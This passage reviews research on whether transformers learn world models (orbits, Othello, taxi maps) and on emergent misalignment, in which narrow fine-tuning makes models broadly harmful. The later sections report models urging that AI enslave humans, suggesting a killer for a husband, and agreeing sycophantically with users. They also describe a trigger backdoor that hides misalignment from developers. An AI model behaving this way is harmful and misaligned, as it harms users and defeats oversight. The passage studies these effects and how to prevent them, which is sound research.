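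## Orbit prediction without a law of gravity

The Waterbirds remedies all gave training extra information about the intended concept. Some researchers hope that large datasets will make this unnecessary, because a model that predicts enough varied data accurately will have to learn the structure behind them. This hope has a precedent in astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

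They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes no planet moves. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

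### Asking the network for forces

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output this force for the planets of our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the recorded positions. Its answers for the remaining positions were poor. A simple program that knew the true masses, positions and velocities, and averaged the forces from the two most similar labelled cases, did well with the same data.

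The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer on thousands of simulated systems to predict only the size of the force. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its answers. This produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of them did not contain the distance. The same method recovered Newton's law all five times from the simple program's answers.

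Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas show that its answers did not follow Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that it had learned several laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search can return a different formula each time when no short formula fits well.

A program can predict orbits with many local rules and no general law. Suppose it stores how far a planet on a circular orbit around a Sun-like star moves in a week, which is 6.899° at the Earth's distance from the Sun and 6.505° at a distance 4% greater. For a planet halfway between, it averages the two and predicts 6.702°. The true figure is 6.697°, so the error is less than a hundredth of the width of one of the network's bins. About 130 entries, each for a distance 4% greater than the last, would cover every distance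 in the simulations. The table would contain nothing about force, and it could not predict the motion of a planet beyond its last entry. This is another example of underspecification, because the table and Newton's law predict the recorded positions almost equally well.

The network may have failed partly for a simpler reason. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, just as heavy and light objects fall equally fast in a vacuum, so the simulated orbits contained almost no information about m₁. The researchers reduced this problem in the symbolic regression test by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although its force increases with one mass and decreases with distance.

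General-purpose language models did not do much better in a small test. The researchers gave three 2025 models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Models of this kind can readily explain Newton's law, which fits the earlier objection about models that grasp human concepts, but most of their answers in this test were poor.

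These failures matter because researchers want to use similar models where nobody knows the underlying law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* mentions predicting the properties of chemical compounds nobody has made yet.

### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the truth probes described earlier, it does not read a model's activations. It examines how the model extrapolates after learning from a few examples:

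1. Choose a supposed world model, which says what state each input is in. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Make many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the model extrapolates using the supposed state, inputs in the same state should get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different ones.

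One of the researchers' simplest examples is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays still. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A dataset might assign the answer 1 to positions 2 and 5 and 0 to the others. After fine-tuning on a few sequences, a model that keeps track of position should give the two sequences the same answer, even if it has seen only one of them. There is no correct answer for a position missing from the dataset, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy.

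For yes-or-no answers, the two scores are

R-IB = Pr[same answer | same state]

D-IB = 1 − Pr[same answer | different states]

A model that always answers "yes" has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

The orbit test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with answers that were linear functions of the state. It measured how close the predictions were instead of whether they matched. The network's predictions were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

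### Othello and the set of legal moves

The researchers also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. Each network's top-ranked next move was legal more than 99% of the time, but the probe scores were low. The table compares two of the designs before and after this training. The last column shows how well each network later learned to identify the colour with more discs.

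| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| Recurrent, trained on games | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

Training on games did not improve either of the transformer's probe scores, but it greatly improved the transformer's accuracy on a new question about the board. A network with a low probe score may therefore still have learned something useful about the state.

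Vafa and colleagues say that models with better probe scores do better on such questions. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report the size of its correlation with accuracy on three questions, but not the sign. The correlations calculated from their tables are about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. The untrained recurrent network strongly influences these correlations because its D-IB of 0.990 gives it by far the highest ratio. The probe may still detect a real weakness, but these results do not show that its scores predict performance on new tasks.

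The researchers found a pattern in the failures, which was that the networks tended to treat different Othello boards alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, the incorrect boards it drew often still allowed exactly the right moves.

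This makes sense for a network that has learned only to predict the next move. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, so a network that predicts legal moves throughout a game must keep more information than which moves are legal now.

### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had already looked for this information in Othello-GPT, a transformer they trained on 20 million random games. Only 0.01% of its preferred moves were illegal. To check whether it had memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained a new copy. The new copy's error rate on the original test games was still only 0.02%.

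They then trained small neural networks to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they used the same method on an untrained network. They also edited the activations so that one square appeared to have different contents, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. On average, the edits reduced wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was using the encoded board to choose its moves.

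*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes the board more simply, by recording whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent rather than whether it is black or white. A linear classifier can read this encoding directly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) questions how much probing can establish, but reports more direct evidence for an internal representation of the board from a wider range of language models.

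A network can represent the board internally without having one general procedure for updating it. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis that describes Othello-GPT's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each handle part of the problem. Together, such rules could produce an accurate board. The Othello studies also test whether a network uses the board for the task it was trained on. A network can do this and still not rely on the board when learning a new task from 100 examples, which is what the inductive-bias probe tests.

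### A street map that looked wrong from outside

Researchers have used both kinds of method on one disputed network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier study by Vafa and others, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate transformer made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan, and the transformer often failed when they forced it to take detours.

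In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of this network and found a largely accurate map. From the activations, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, and in none of them without the edit.

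The network made mistakes despite having a map because it stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. When a taxi had already made many turns and was still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could become stronger. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the original test. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also raised the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, though many still failed.

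The network also grouped intersections by their legal turns, much as the Othello networks grouped boards by their legal moves. This made some mistakes harmless, because when the network mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other. A network can therefore tend to group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map.

The quality of the map depended heavily on the training data. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1% of intersections to the same standard in a network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes instead of random ones. The training objective also mattered. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025) train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in a sequence. In a smaller taxi network, this raised the share of street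 connections that Beckmann and colleagues could decode from 81.9% to 94.8%.

### When a transformer encodes the force

Two replies from 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. One, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argues that the network had learned the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. In a repeat of the solar-system test, the forces that the fine-tuned network predicted for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, so they mostly rose when they should have fallen. A method that left the network unchanged gave correlations above 0.85 for the planets where fine-tuning had failed badly. It was less successful elsewhere, with a correlation of only 0.4 for Venus and an average error of about 70% in the size of the force for Uranus.

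Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead changed how the network learns. They traced part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins, which the network had to treat as unrelated symbols at the start of training. Even after training, its internal codes for the bins gave only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the coordinates during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors.

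They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The table shows how well linear probes could recover each kind of quantity from the activations, with an R² of 1 being perfect.

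| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

This result contradicts any claim that transformers cannot learn to represent gravitational force. The original finding still holds for the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, but the new result shows that the outcome depends on the form of the input and the length of the context. The new task was also easier, because every star had the same mass and the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. Liu and colleagues also did not apply the inductive-bias probe, so a network that encodes the force precisely might still not use it when learning a new task.

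A more direct approach is to add the physics to the loss. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) trains planetary models to predict the next position and also to predict force, energy and angular momentum from their internal states.

The network that sees 100 positions has learned an ellipse rule that is true of its training data, where every orbit is an ellipse. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu points out that people can predict the path of a flying ball without solving Newton's equations. But the ellipse rule would fail if a second large planet pulled the first off its ellipse, whereas a network that calculated forces could in principle add the second planet's force.

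On the orbits that Liu and colleagues tested, however, longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. A developer who picked the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore get a less precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they already knew that two are enough for Newton's equations.

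## Language models that learn a broader lesson than their fine-tuning examples

The orbit network seems to have learned something narrower than the law of gravity, but language models can learn a much broader lesson than their training examples teach. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and Nature later published the study.

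### Insecure code and its controls

According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 6,000 coding examples. Every answer contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports. It also gave harmful answers to neutral, unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a woman tired of her husband to consider hiring a killer. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* puts the rate of such harmful answers at 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

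Several comparisons narrowed down the cause. A model trained on the same requests but with secure code gave no harmful answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. Training on only 500 different examples had little effect. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. That model gave no harmful answers either.

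The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The model gave harmful answers to other questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

### Which rule the examples single out

The controls make sense if we compare three rules that a model might follow:

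| Rule | Ordinary coding request | Request for insecure code for a class | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | Secure code | Insecure code | Helpful answer |
| Write insecure code, but otherwise help | Insecure code | Insecure code | Helpful answer |
| Harm the user | Insecure code | Insecure code | Harmful answer |

The original GPT-4o roughly follows the rule "help the user". The main dataset contradicts that rule, because users made ordinary requests and got insecure code. The other two rules fit all 6,000 examples equally well, so this is another case of underspecification. "Help the user" also fits the educational dataset, so training on that dataset is unlikely to replace it.

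A model that learns to harm users from examples of insecure code has learned a rule that includes those examples as a special case. It still writes insecure code for new requests, but it also harms users in other ways. This differs from the usual shortcut, in which a model relies on a separate cue, such as the grass that often appears with cows. Held-out coding requests cannot reveal the broader rule, even in another programming language, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user" lead to different behaviour only when the request is about something other than code.

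Developers usually want a model to generalize this broadly. They fine-tune it on helpful conversations about a limited number of subjects and rely on it to be helpful on other subjects.

### Why the broad rule wins

The data don't favour "harm the user" over "write insecure code, but otherwise help", so which one a model learns depends on inductive bias. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their smaller models also showed the broader harmful behaviour more clearly than models trained on insecure code had. One with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 40% of the time and was coherent 99% of the time.

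Soligo and colleagues also looked for a way to teach a model only the bad advice. They avoided the broad effect by adding a KL-divergence term to the loss, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so a term like this can penalise a model for changing its answers on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the main result, that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model's weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights shift slightly.

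Fine-tuning can favour a broad rule over a narrow one when the broad rule needs a smaller change in the weights. Suppose a model will give bad medical advice once the score of such advice has risen by 6, and two weights, both starting at zero, can raise that score. Each unit of weight a adds 2 to the score of bad advice on every subject, because the model already has a strong general pattern for harmful answers. Each unit of weight b adds only ½, and only on medical questions. Reaching 6 would take 3 units of a alone or 12 units of b alone. Ordinary training changes a four times as fast as b and stops near a = 2.8 and b = 0.7. The score of bad advice on every other subject has then risen by about 5.6, almost as much as on medicine. A penalty for changing answers on other subjects would push training towards b.

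Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution without such a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for two runs with matching training loss where one produced a model that behaved clearly better on other subjects, and found none. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because step-size schedules do not favour narrow solutions.

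### A villain from the training text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the general pattern inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect did not depend on code by fine-tuning the model on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

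They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became harmful, and they also subtracted features from the misaligned models' activations. They limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

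Ten features controlled the behaviour best. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models much less harmful. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss because it makes the insecure code or bad advice in the examples more probable. It also makes the model give bad answers to other questions.

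Later work supports part of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 62% by adding a single feature. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with random directions. This makes it less likely that the persona directions merely reflect a change that fine-tuning created.

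The broad lesson varies with the fine-tuning examples, even when they all lead to harmful answers, so the idea of a single evil character is too simple. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Wang and colleagues found no feature that reproduced the full pattern of behavior of any fine-tuned model.

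### How often it happens

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the completions. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions of that sentence, the speaker took armed revenge if the model had been trained on insecure code, but ended the friendship if it had been trained on secure code. To separate the effect of the code's flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general, they counted a model as misaligned only if it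 scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both random seeds tested. Three more did so with only one seed, as one would expect if chance sometimes decides between rules that fit the data equally well. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, but Turner and colleagues induced the effect in much smaller models with other datasets.

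In the original method, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Other studies use different cut-offs, so their misalignment rates are not directly comparable.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used the same procedure for eight open models and 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the bad answers cause the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened,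 so the single rate that most studies report doesn't show what the model has learned. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Malice, lost restraint or too much training

Some researchers doubt that the models learn anything like "harm the user". *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning removes the restraints OpenAI had added and returns GPT-4o to something closer to the original text predictor. Results from Zhang and colleagues give this some support. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the purely pretrained model also tended to draw more from the fine-tuned ones, although the correlation was only about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most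 downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some, which is hard to explain if the models were learning to harm the user.

Lost restraint does not fully explain the misalignment. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them, yet it did worse on several other tests of misalignment. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had far fewer restraints to lose.

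Schreiber and Goldstein instead attribute the misalignment to training the models for too long. They saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became measurably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

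This is useful to developers, but it does not show that the early copies had learned only the narrow rule. A copy counted as safe if the test found no significant difference between it and a secure-code copy, so the test could miss a small difference. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic-persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, although the model still gave no harmful answers in the test.

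The broad lesson can also be easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's harmful answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recovered after very few good examples, but attributes most of this to the length of the answers. When the lengths were equal, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. A quick recovery may therefore depend partly on a surface feature of the new examples, and doesn't guarantee the model will stay well behaved after further training.

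### Inoculation prompting

If the context of an answer affects what a model learns from it, developers could change the context on purpose. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this idea. The method adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes the request when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both on other subjects. They also tried adding an instruction to every training prompt while keeping the answers the same. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

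For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced harmful answers after training on either insecure code or examples of cheating at harmless tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had learned the narrow behaviour.

The same instruction also helped with a dataset in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers without it had caused some misalignment, although nothing in them was harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had associated the answers with bad intentions, and that the instruction accounted for those intentions in advance.

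The cross-entropy loss explains why an instruction can have this effect, because it depends on the probability the model gives an answer after the whole prompt, including any added instruction. Suppose the original model would write a certain flawed answer with a probability of 1% after an ordinary request, but 80% after an instruction to be malicious. The loss is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. The push to make the answer more likely therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.20, much as the push to learn the bird weakened once a network could rely on the background. Training then does much less to make the model malicious in general. The model learns any remaining malice with the instruction in the prompt, and may display it mainly when the instruction is present. In the original study's educational control, the user's request probably had the same effect.

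Experiments by Tan and colleagues fit this explanation. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, but a similarly worded one with no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though the phrase had no link to Spanish before. The same method worked less well for an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

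Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on programming tasks, yet some still worked well as inoculations. These instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the model's answers.

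Inoculation can also suppress an ordinary shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. When the training prompts, but not the test prompts, included an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the shortcut. An instruction that named a different topic, such as food, worked much less well. Like the group labels for Waterbirds, this method requires someone to know what the misleading cue is.

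In another experiment, a model was trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed solution was always correct. "Confirm correct solutions" and "confirm every solution" fit this data equally well, and the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this. The exact wording mattered, as replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

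Inoculation also does not erase what a model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that a short instruction about the security of the model's code could still bring out harmful answers on other subjects, even though it did not ask for them. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could miss this behavior.

### When a model trains on its own answers

Developers often continue training a model on its own answers, which can reinforce a lesson that was too broad. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or on repeated attempts, usually without human labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. They had trained some of them on arithmetic problems like those above, in which the user was always right.

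Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and cheating on tasks in 63%. But it reduced sycophancy, here meaning agreement with users' wrong answers, in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. For the shortcut in restaurant reviews, it helped in about half the runs and made things worse in the rest.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably. Suppose a simplified method takes three answers to a question and trains the model on the majority answer. If the model agrees with a wrong solution 80% of the time, the majority answer will agree about 90% of the time, but if it gives harmful advice 20% of the time, the majority answer will be harmful about 10% of the time. In the experiment, sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and confirmation, while cheating took many forms.

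Choosing among answers explains only some of the results. When the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection, sycophancy hardly changed. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 percentage points when they chose the answer the model was most confident in, and by 7.8 when they asked the model to revise its own draft. But training without selection reduced emergent misalignment about as often as the consistency methods did, so much of that reduction probably came from training on new text.

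The effect of consistency training also depended on a model's earlier training. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions that had only been pretrained and left it almost unchanged in versions trained to follow instructions. A model could also improve on one kind of misbehaviour without becoming safer in general. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.
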